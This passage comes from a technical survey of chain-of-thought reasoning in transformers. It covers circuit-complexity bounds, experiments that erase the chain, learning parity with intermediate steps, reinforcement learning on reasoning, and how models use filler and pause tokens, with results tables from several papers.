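Real attention can average over many positions, which lets it count, so a single pass can in principle compute parity. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply directly to real models, though it may better describe what they learn. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that recorded the running parity only after every k-th bit. The models succeeded when k was at most about three. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the input's length.

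Constructions based on Turing machines greatly overstate how long chains of thought need to be. A Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach a stored value, while an ordinary computer can go straight to any address. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer can therefore take around t² steps on a Turing machine. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) avoids this slowdown by simulating the ordinary computer directly. After each instruction, the model writes the memory changes as pairs of an address and a value. To read from an address later, it uses attention to find the latest pair with that address.

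Each instruction takes about w tokens, where w is the number of bits in a memory address, or about w² if the program multiplies or divides. Sorting 1,000 items takes roughly 10,000 instructions with addresses of about 14 bits. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 140,000 tokens, compared with 100 million by way of a Turing machine. A model that writes out each value can't do much better, because writing w bits with a fixed alphabet takes a number of tokens proportional to w.

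Li, Svete and colleagues proved this for transformers whose width grows slowly with the input. Their constructions for fixed-width transformers need either an added recurrent layer or hidden vectors in place of written tokens.

### Erasing the chain

These constructions show what some transformer could do with written steps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead asked how well any existing transformer could do without the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that polynomial-size, constant-depth threshold circuits can reach on it as the input grows. If the ceiling is below 100%, some of the accuracy above it has to come from serial computation. They proved three theorems.

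If a model writes its chain as usual and the chain is then replaced by something that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or a copy of the question, the necessity theorem implies that the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The passes that produced the original chain, however many there were, no longer affect the answer. The answer depends only on the replacement and one last pass, which together form a constant-depth circuit.

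The depth theorem implies that no constant-depth method can closely imitate a useful chain of thought. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a task where constant-depth computation has an accuracy ceiling of 2%. Any constant-depth method of generating chains must then produce a distribution of chains at least 0.88 away from the model's own, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If the distributions were closer, the model could use the imitated chains to beat the ceiling. Therefore, no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens.

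The locality theorem is simpler. The model gives its answer in one pass after the chain ends, so a constant-depth circuit must be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain. Any serial work beyond constant depth has to happen in the chain.

He and colleagues tested the theorems on lists of n elements of a mathematical group, which the model has to combine in order. Some transformers learned to write the running result after each element, while others learned to answer in one pass, with the running results as training targets at every position. The table gives approximate accuracy in percent for models with four layers and lists of 128 elements.

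| Elements | Guessing | Ceiling | One pass | With chain | Chain erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers added modulo 60 | 1.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 |
| A solvable group of 60 elements | 1.7 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 1.7 |
| All 120 rearrangements of five objects | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 100 | 0.8 |
| The 60 rearrangements made by an even number of swaps | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 100 | 1.7 |

For all 120 rearrangements, the ceiling is twice the success rate of guessing because a circuit can determine whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half the answers. The ceilings in the last two rows depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, but the three theorems do not.

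Erasing the chain reduced accuracy to chance in every row, including the two where the ceiling is 100%. A single pass can add numbers modulo 60, but a model that has always had a chain to read never learns to do it that way. The theorem implies a drop to chance on the last task, but the drop isn't good evidence that the task is serial, since easy tasks produce it too. The one-pass column is better evidence, although its 25% for the solvable group reflects a failure of learning rather than a lack of depth, because the model learned only part of the shortcut.

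The number of layers mattered for models without a chain. On the last task, models with two, four and eight layers could track about the first 8, 30 and 110 elements. That is several elements per layer, which suggests that the models combine many of them in parallel, much as people working in pairs can merge the cup swaps.

He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write only every k-th running result. All of these models failed, even when k was 2. Training better explains the failure for small k, because a four-layer pass can combine about 30 elements when it gets a training target at each one. The researchers take the failures to show that a chain has to grow with the input, but a chain of n/2 steps does grow with the input.

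He and colleagues then gave the problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest got 62% right on lists of four elements and 29% on lists of eight. When its chain of thought was replaced by filler, it scored at most 3%, and the same happened with the solvable groups, where they had wrongly expected almost no drop. A model with dozens of layers can combine four elements in one pass, so the ceiling can't explain the drop on four-element lists either. These models evidently solve the problem by working through the list in writing and have no other method available.

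Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the harder AIME 2024. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33 to 45% of the shuffled chains. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the AIME 2024 problems, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of those halves.

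These figures show how much the models rely on their chains, but not how much the problems require one, since the ceilings of these benchmarks are unknown and a model trained to answer in one pass might do better. A drop in accuracy after shuffling may reflect only how a model reads its chain. He et al. constructed two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly, yet shuffling the tokens leaves one's accuracy unchanged and reduces the other's almost to chance.

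### What the theorems leave out

The constructions use weights chosen by hand, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions don't imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained only on final answers did no better than chance on all four groups, even when they just had to add eight numbers modulo 60. The constructions also never make mistakes, but a trained model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't recover from an error finishes a 1,000-step chain correctly only 37% of the time.

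Like the TC0 bound, a ceiling describes what happens as the input grows. For any fixed input length, a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table, so the theorems don't give the length at which a particular model starts to need written steps.

Some of the results also depend on unproved conjectures, though none assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its stronger form. The constructions and the lower bound for parity need no conjecture.

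Some proofs that written steps help need no conjecture, but they rely on limits other than serial depth. If a transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, a single pass can't compute parity, but only because it can't count. If its width is fixed, a single pass does only about n² work, so it can't solve problems in P that need n³. Written steps might help there just by allowing more total work. For transformers that can count and whose width isn't fixed, the case for serial depth itself still rests on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1, or at least from P.

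## Learning to produce useful steps

A hand-built transformer can follow the ball through any list of swaps, but a trained one gets its weights from gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the model's errors. If no small change reduces the errors noticeably, training fails even though a solution exists. Written steps can also help with training, even on problems that a single pass could solve in principle.

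### Why parity is hard to learn from answers

In the subset parity problem, the input is a string of, say, 64 bits, and the answer is whether a secret set of 32 positions contains an even or odd number of ones. The model sees strings with their answers and must work out which positions are in the set. A model that knows 31 of the 32 positions makes as many errors as one that knows none, because the last bit still changes the answer half the time.

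Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain the difficulty with an earlier bound on the gradient, the list of numbers that determines how training changes each weight. Any two different sets give the same answer on exactly half of all strings, so their answers are uncorrelated. If the target is one of N uncorrelated functions, chosen at random, then

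Var(gradient) ≤ F² / N

The variance is over the possible targets, and F bounds the size of the model's own gradients. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 positions from 64, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret set is typically less than a billionth of F. Rounding errors or noise from the random choice of examples can easily be larger than this part. The examples do contain enough information to identify the secret set, since solving them as simultaneous equations takes only about as many examples as there are bits.

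Intermediate steps replace this problem with 31 easy ones. The model finds the parity of each pair of secret positions, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one is left. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, parity is a product. If one step combines bits 1 and 4, multiplying its correct result by those two bits always gives 1, so the products add up to 100,000 over 100,000 examples. For any other pair of bits, the products are +1 or −1 at random, and their sum is typically around +300 or −300. The gradient therefore clearly increases attention to bits 1 and 4.

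Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can then learn any subset parity in a single large update, given somewhat more than d² examples for strings of d bits. This result uses teacher forcing, which means that during training the model reads the correct earlier results instead of its own. Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spoil the later steps, so the model needs a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones produce usable results. With the filter, it can learn the parity of a set of k positions in log₂(k) updates. In both cases the feed-forward layer can compute the parity of two bits from the start, so the model only has to learn which positions to attend to.

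In experiments with 64 bits and 32 secret positions, a model trained only on final answers failed completely, even though applying its layer 31 times in a row gave it enough depth. Its output stayed halfway between the two possible answers. Another model was trained on the steps, but without teacher forcing or the filter. Its errors on the steps fell, but its final answers never improved. Models trained with either teacher forcing or the filter learned the task.

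He and colleagues found something similar for ordinary parity, where the answer depends on every bit. Models trained to write the running parity scored 100% on strings of 8 to 256 bits. Models trained only on the answer scored 66% at 8 bits and 50% on longer strings, which is no better than guessing, and adding filler tokens didn't help. But when models were trained to predict the running parity at every position, without writing a chain, 15 of 18 training runs solved the task in one pass. For parity, the training signal evidently matters more than the extra depth.

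Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved the first positive result of this kind, for a simple recurrent network. With subtask labels, the number of updates the network needs to learn subset parity grows polynomially with the number of bits. Without them, it grows exponentially, at least when training uses the full gradient rather than random batches. They also tested a transformer the size of Google's BERT-base, which learned 32-bit subset parity easily with subtask labels but learned nothing in 2 million training steps without them.

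Wies and colleagues extended their theorem to every problem in P by treating each gate of a circuit as a subtask. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn some of these problems from answers alone. But writing the labels for the subtasks requires knowing the circuit, and anyone who knows the circuit can already solve the problem.

### Globality and the inductive scratchpad

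*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how hard a task is to learn, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, give some information about the answer. This information may shrink as the input length n grows, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/n. Subset parity with k secret positions has a globality degree of k, provided k is at most n/2, because any k − 1 bits reveal nothing about the answer. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows.

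They proved that high globality prevents learning for one version of a task about rings. In the basic version, 2n points form either one ring or two rings of equal size. The input lists the links between points, and the model has to decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A model with 10 million parameters couldn't learn the task within 100,000 updates when n was 7 or more.

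Models can fail in practice on tasks with low globality. Ordinary parity has the lowest possible globality degree because the count of ones determines the answer, yet the answer-only models of He and colleagues failed on it.

A scratchpad doesn't remove the barrier by itself. When training scores only the final answer, the model starts by filling the scratchpad with tokens unrelated to the task, and the error in the answer contains almost no information about which tokens would be better. Abbe and colleagues proved that a model trained this way can't learn their version of the ring task, and they conjecture that the same holds for all tasks with high globality.

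Steps help when each one has low globality given the steps before it. Each step of a running parity depends on only two tokens, the previous result and the next bit. In the ring task, the model can follow the links from one of the marked points and write down each point it passes. This lowers the globality degree to 3, and transformers learn the task easily.

Models that learn to write useful steps may do so only for the number of steps in their training data. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on problems with 24 points that took 6 steps to solve, and it soon solved those perfectly. It failed on problems with 24 points that took 12 steps. In an ordinary scratchpad, each step can attend to all the earlier ones, so the model can learn rules that depend on how many steps it has already written.

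Their inductive scratchpad prevents this. A special token separates the states, such as the current point on the ring. While the model writes a new state, a mask hides every earlier state except the last, and the software renumbers the positions as if that state came immediately after the question. Every step then has the same form, so the model has to learn only one rule for turning the question and the current state into the next state.

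| Task with inductive scratchpad | Longest in training | Longest solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ring task, 24 points | 6 steps | 12 steps |
| Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits |
| Addition, random spaces between digits | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Addition, digits shifted at each step | 4 digits | 26 digits |

The parity and addition results depend on changes to the input format, and the second addition method uses the least natural format. The designer also has to know what belongs in the state, because the model can't access earlier information unless it is in the state or the question.

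### Solving longer problems than those in training

Two years earlier, *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had found that neither larger models nor ordinary scratchpads solved this problem. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters on parity with 10 to 21 bits, and all of them failed on longer strings. Fine-tuning with a scratchpad of running parities failed in much the same way. On strings that were too long, the model made mistakes even in the first few steps, which it handled well on shorter strings. Anil and colleagues concluded that the extra bits drew attention away from the right one.

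Prompting worked much better than fine-tuning. The prompt turned parity into a story about a coin that some people flip and others don't, and gave the 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few short worked examples. LaMDA could then track the coin through up to 20 people with accuracy well above chance. The story numbered and named each person, and the written steps repeated those labels, as in "(3) After Ward flips, coin becomes heads". The labels probably made the next flip easier to find than the next bit in an unlabelled row.

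Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that training can produce chains that extend to longer problems, including problems that are complete for NC1. Their inputs are lists of linked instructions such as x₂ = g₂(x₁), and the model writes the value of each variable in turn. To find the next instruction, attention looks for the one that uses the variable just computed, wherever it is in the list. The proof has several conditions:

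- The transformer has one layer and no positional encoding, so it finds instructions by their content alone.
- Each instruction enters the model as one unit with fixed slots, and training can change only the parts of attention that compare variable names.
- Training supplies the correct earlier steps. The feed-forward network first learns single steps, then stays fixed while attention learns from longer problems, starting with two steps.
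- A cap limits the model's output scores.
- The guarantees apply as the vocabulary size d grows, with far fewer states and actions than variable names.

How far the model generalises depends on the actions. In addition modulo 6, exactly one action leads from any state to any other. For actions like these, training on problems of one and two steps is enough for the model to solve problems of up to about d^c steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

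The cup puzzle is harder because the model can often get the right answer from the wrong instruction. For example, 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five cups move the ball from place 2 to place 5. As a result, attention learns to focus less sharply, and the proof guarantees only that the model can solve problems twice as long as those in training. However, the model can write out solutions to these longer problems, train on them and double the length again, until it runs out of variable names.

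A model trained on five steps of addition modulo 6 was nearly perfect at 160 steps. For rearrangements of five objects, a model reached 160 steps after training on its own solutions in three rounds, at 10, 20 and 40 steps.

The proof is compatible with the failures that Anil and colleagues observed, because it assumes a format in which the next instruction is easy to find. Huang and colleagues suggest that positional encodings cause many such failures. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Anil and colleagues padded their strings to keep the right bit always at the same distance, it helped only partly.

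### Learning from correct answers

So far, someone has had to supply the steps. A pretrained language model can learn without supplied steps because, unlike an untrained model, it already writes sensible ones some of the time. Training can make the successful attempts more common.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each of thousands of questions. They kept only the attempts with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. Questions the model got wrong gave no training data, so the model eventually stopped improving. For those questions, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint before training.

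The STaR experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With worked examples in the prompt, it initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of STaR, it scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions, STaR scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for training on answers alone. STaR's filter checks the final answer but not the reasoning, so a random guess on a CommonsenseQA question has a one-in-five chance of passing.

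STaR approximates reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts earn rewards and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇J = E[R · ∇ log p(steps, answer | question)]

Wrong attempts have R = 0 and drop out, just as they do in STaR's filter.

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, as it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero started from a pretrained model without any fine-tuning on worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and simple rules rewarded correct answers and the required format. Training then compared each response's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

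Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format rewards are equal, each correct response gets an advantage A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, which provides no training signal.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its average response grew steadily longer, to hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. At step 8,200, the researchers raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The old limit had probably been cutting off useful reasoning.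 *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the same joint rise in accuracy and length for Qwen2.5-32B.

The parity task suggests a simple reason why responses grow longer during reinforcement learning. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), transformers train first on a mixture of parity answers with and without the full chain of steps, then with reinforcement learning. A model that can't compute parity in one pass gets half its answers right when it skips the chain, while a correct chain always ends in the right answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore favours the longer responses that include chains. On some tasks, though, overlong chains hurt performance.

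Reinforcement learning still needs some early successes. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) analyses subset parity on d bits under simplified assumptions about the starting model. The chance of sampling a particular valid chain falls by a factor of roughly d/log d with each extra step. Starting with short problems helps because the model can solve them by chance, and what it learns makes it more likely to solve longer ones.

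### New compositions or existing ones

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it might only increase how often the model produces solutions it could already reach. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the original model does as well as the trained one when k is large, training has mostly selected existing solutions.

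*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a growing body of research that supports this view, partly because a solution that the model never samples can't earn a reward. It also cites experiments on artificial tasks in which pass@k rose substantially after training. The paper itself argues that training on solvable subtasks lets the model build longer solutions that were absent before.

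The two views are closer than they sound. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a billion attempts, so no practical amount of sampling would find the solution. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model solves the 30-step problem 21% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but before this training it had almost no chance of producing the full solution.

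*Composition-RL* tests something close to this. *Composition-RL* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with training that also links problems in pairs, so that one depends on the other. The test links three problems, one more than in training. These are the average percentages correct:

| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained with linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
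| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Training on combinations of two problems also improved accuracy on combinations of three. Models without this training already solved 40 to 70% of the longer combinations, so the higher average accuracy could come from solving them more reliably rather than from a new ability.

Theory suggests that success depends on the task and the starting model. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, proved that models can efficiently learn a composition from outcome rewards when correct intermediate steps clearly improve the chance of a correct answer. Without that advantage, training may settle on an inferior composition, and in some cases the quality of the starting model determines whether it does.

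## Filler and pause tokens

A chain of thought gives a model both useful text and extra tokens. Researchers use filler tokens to test whether the extra tokens help on their own. Filler is the same for every problem, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300. A pause token is a special filler token that a model learns to use during training. Padding is the theorists' term for blank tokens at the end of the input. In a 2022 ablation by Wei and colleagues, dots didn't help LaMDA. But many models released since 2024 get more answers right with filler, even though it can't add serial steps.

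### Width without depth

A transformer processes a dot like any other token. A hundred dots therefore give the model a hundred more vectors to compute with at each layer, and the answer position can read the results through attention.

But a dot can't bring a result back to the first layer, because it is the same token whatever the model has worked out so far. In a 40-layer model with 1,000 dots, the longest chain of sequential computation is still 40 layers. And because the dots are fixed in advance, the software can process them all at once, along with the question.

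In the cup puzzle, a model that writes down the ball's place only has to apply one swap per pass. If dots replace the written places, the second pass receives a dot instead of "place 2", so the model has to start again from the list of swaps and merge them in pairs. Merging eight swaps takes three rounds, whether eight or eighty dots follow them. The dots give the model more positions in which to merge swaps, but the second round still can't start until the first has finished.

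With a huge number of dots, the model could find the ball by brute force. If the ball could be in any of five places after each of the eight swaps, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible routes, and the model could give each route its own dot. It would check all the routes against the swaps at the same time, and the answer position would read the final place from the one dot whose route matched. This takes fewer rounds than merging, but every extra swap multiplies the number of dots by five, so twenty swaps would take about 95 trillion dots.

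### What padding can compute

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman had already explained in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) why padding can't take a transformer beyond TC0. A constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can imitate a transformer on n tokens. With n³ blanks added, the circuit has to handle about n³ tokens, so it is larger, but its size is still polynomial in n and its depth is still constant.

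Merrill and Sabharwal used logic to show that padding lets transformers solve every problem in TC0. Any such problem can be written as a sentence about positions in the input, using phrases such as "there is a position i", "for every position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". For example, the sentence might be "there are positions i, j and k whose numbers add up to zero". With n³ blanks, each combination of i, j and k has its own blank, where the transformer checks whether its three numbers add up to zero.

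The model then removes one phrase at a time. To resolve "there is a position k", each blank attends to all the blanks with the same i and j. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the average is above zero exactly when some k works. For "most", the model compares the average with one half. The number of layers depends on how deeply the phrases are nested in the sentence, and that nesting doesn't change with the length of the input.

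The construction uses the same assumptions as Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier work on chain of thought, including O(log n) bits per number. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends the result to other types of attention and other vector widths, as long as each position has enough memory to store its place in the sequence. To get past TC0, Merrill and Sabharwal had to repeat the layers as well as add padding. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as workspace and repetition as a source of depth.

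These results leave open whether a transformer could solve the same problems without the blanks. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that some problems do require them if each number has a fixed number of bits. In its construction, every gate and every wire of a circuit gets its own pause token. One transformer layer copies values along the wires, and the next computes the gates. With polynomially many pause tokens, the model can compute everything in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. Without pause tokens, circuits of some fixed polynomial size, say n⁵, can simulate any such model, and some problems in AC0 require larger circuits.

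This proof allows a different transformer for each input length. When one procedure has to generate the transformers for all lengths, London and Kanade could prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers and with more than polynomially many pause tokens. With O(log n) bits of precision, they couldn't prove that pause tokens add anything. A proof would require strong lower bounds for threshold circuits. The best general bounds they could cite apply to circuits with barely more than n wires, while attention alone connects about n² pairs of positions.

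Pause tokens also can't replace layers. London and Kanade proved that for any fixed number of layers, a model with some larger fixed number of layers can compute functions that the shallower model can't compute with any polynomial number of pause tokens. The result applies to models with a fixed number of bits of precision and doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

### Teaching a model to use blanks

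A language model trained on ordinary text is unlikely to learn to do useful computation at filler tokens such as a row of dots. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) inserted pause tokens at random places in the pretraining text. They excluded predictions of pause tokens from the training loss, so the model could use those positions to prepare for later text. Models trained this way improved on several benchmarks, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. Adding pause tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

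Pfau and colleagues chose tasks for which extra width ought to matter. In their version of 3SUM, the model reads a list of short digit strings and decides whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. With dots, the model can use each dot to add one pair, and the next layer can then check whether the list contains the third number needed.

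The researchers trained small Llama models with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of six items with three digits each, the models learned the task with or without dots. On lists of 12 items, models with dots scored 100%. Models without dots scored 66%, close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as many passes over the data.

To check that the model was computing at the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze a model trained on lists of 14 items and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% when the layer could use 60% of them. That is about what the pair method predicts, since 14 items make 91 pairs and the model had 184 dots.

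In the second task, the model counts the pairs of numbers that add up to zero, but every digit has been shifted by an amount given only in the last token. The model can't start counting while it reads the list, so it needs extra tokens afterwards to do the computation. The best of five models scored 93.6% with filler tokens, 95.1% with a written chain of thought and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would score 63%.

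The models learned to use the dots only when they also trained on written chains. Half of the training examples contained these chains instead of dots, and on 3SUM the chains listed the sum of every pair in a fixed order. No sum depended on an earlier one, so the model could transfer the method to the dots. Models trained on dots alone scored about 71% on lists of 14, no better than models with no intermediate tokens. When later steps in the chains depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, the models got no benefit from dots in eight of nine runs.

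London and Kanade found something similar with parity. Their two-layer transformers never did better than chance when trained only on the final answer. They also trained models with n pause tokens, where the label for each token stated whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. These models learned parity on much longer strings than models without pause tokens, which had fallen to chance by 100 bits. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models without pause tokens were trained on running parities instead. But removing the causal mask from those models also helped a great deal, keeping them nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. Pause tokens therefore seem to help partly because they come after the question and can attend to all of it, which most positions in the question can't do.

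### From no gain to six points

Commercial models up to 2023 mostly did not benefit from filler tokens. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. In 2023, GPT-4 gained about ten points on GSM8K with filler but showed no clear gain on three other kinds of mathematics problem.

For *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models in December 2025. He collected 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from a contest for American middle schools. The prompt included ten solved examples and an instruction to give only a number. After the problem, the prompt contained either nothing more, a count from 1 to 300, or more copies of the problem.

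The count raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0%, far more than chance would explain. Five copies of the problem gave 51.2%. A row of dots or 300 words of nonsense Latin worked about as well as counting. Greenblatt also generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, for which he used a count to 100 or ten copies. These are the percentages correct for some of the models:

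| Model | Competition: no filler | Count to 300 | 5 copies | Arithmetic: no filler | Count to 100 | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
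| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the largest loss, with counting cutting its arithmetic accuracy by 21 points. Repeating the problems raised its accuracy by 15 points, so the model can evidently use extra positions, and perhaps the numbers in the count got mixed up with the numbers in the problem. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse in all four comparisons, though most of the differences could be due to chance. Too much filler also hurts. A count to 1,000 lowered GPT-4.1's arithmetic score from 15.8% to 11.0%, and Opus 4.5 did worse with a count to 1,000 than with a count to 100.

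Repeating the problem helped more reliably than counting, especially for weaker models. The earliest model to benefit measurably was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, whose score rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with five copies. One likely reason is that the mask prevents tokens at the start of a problem from attending to the end, but every token in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. In a related result, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a masked transformer with L layers can imitate an unmasked one of the same depth if the input is followed by L blocks of blanks, each as long as the input.

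These problems weren't chosen to suit parallel computation, and most competition problems need several steps in order. But a model can have enough layers to do those steps, and extra positions may then help with the parts it can do in parallel, such as separate branches of an arithmetic expression. Greenblatt says his results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic, even on word problems.

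### Did the prompt's wording cause the gain?

Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler would provide extra space to process the problem. A commenter objected that this might explain the gain. Language models are sensitive to wording, and the prompt might simply suggest that a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt then ran Opus 4.5 with several versions of the prompt:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
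|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2 |
| Filler, with the explanation | 51.1 |
| Filler, without the explanation | 50.4 |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1 |
| The explanation, but no filler | 45.8 |

The gain appeared whenever filler was present, however the prompt described it, and almost vanished when the prompt described filler that was missing. This answers the objection for Opus 4.5, the only model he checked. But an outsider can't determine from a closed model's answers whether it computes anything at the filler positions or merely behaves differently after a long gap.

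### GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a similar test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, in a wider study of what models can do without written reasoning. The model was instructed to answer immediately, and none of about 71,000 responses used hidden reasoning tokens. The table gives accuracy without filler, then the change in percentage points when the prompt included a count up to each number.

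| Benchmark | No filler | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1 | +2.1 | +6.5 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.4 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hash | 20.4 | +1.1 | +2.2 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Scheming (Numeric) | 92.5 | −14.2 | −12.3 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

Counting to 500 eliminated more than half of Astra's errors in competition mathematics. The benchmark's label, "ryan_math", suggests that these are Greenblatt's problems. If so, Astra with filler scored about 89.5%, close to the 90.6% that Opus 4.5 scored on nearly the same set with up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning. Astra also gained twice as much from filler as Opus 4.5 did, so the benefit hasn't disappeared as models have become better at answering directly.

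The gain was much smaller on the hash benchmark, which the post lists among tasks that need serial reasoning. This would be expected if filler adds only width, but a single comparison is weak evidence. Astra already scored 99% or above on three other benchmarks, so it had little room to improve.

The only clear losses were on the numeric scheming benchmark, which has just 106 questions, and Astra answered each one only once per condition. The losses were largest with short counts and were no longer clearly different from zero at 500 and 1,000. Still, they show that filler can hurt even a model that uses it well on other tasks.

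### Reading the computation at the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens at the filler positions inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models that had no special training with filler. One task was to add two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another was to solve linked equations, such as finding 3b − 79 given that a = 51 and b = 2a − 21. The table gives accuracy in percent without filler and with the best or near-best amount of it.

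| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 54 → 72 | – |
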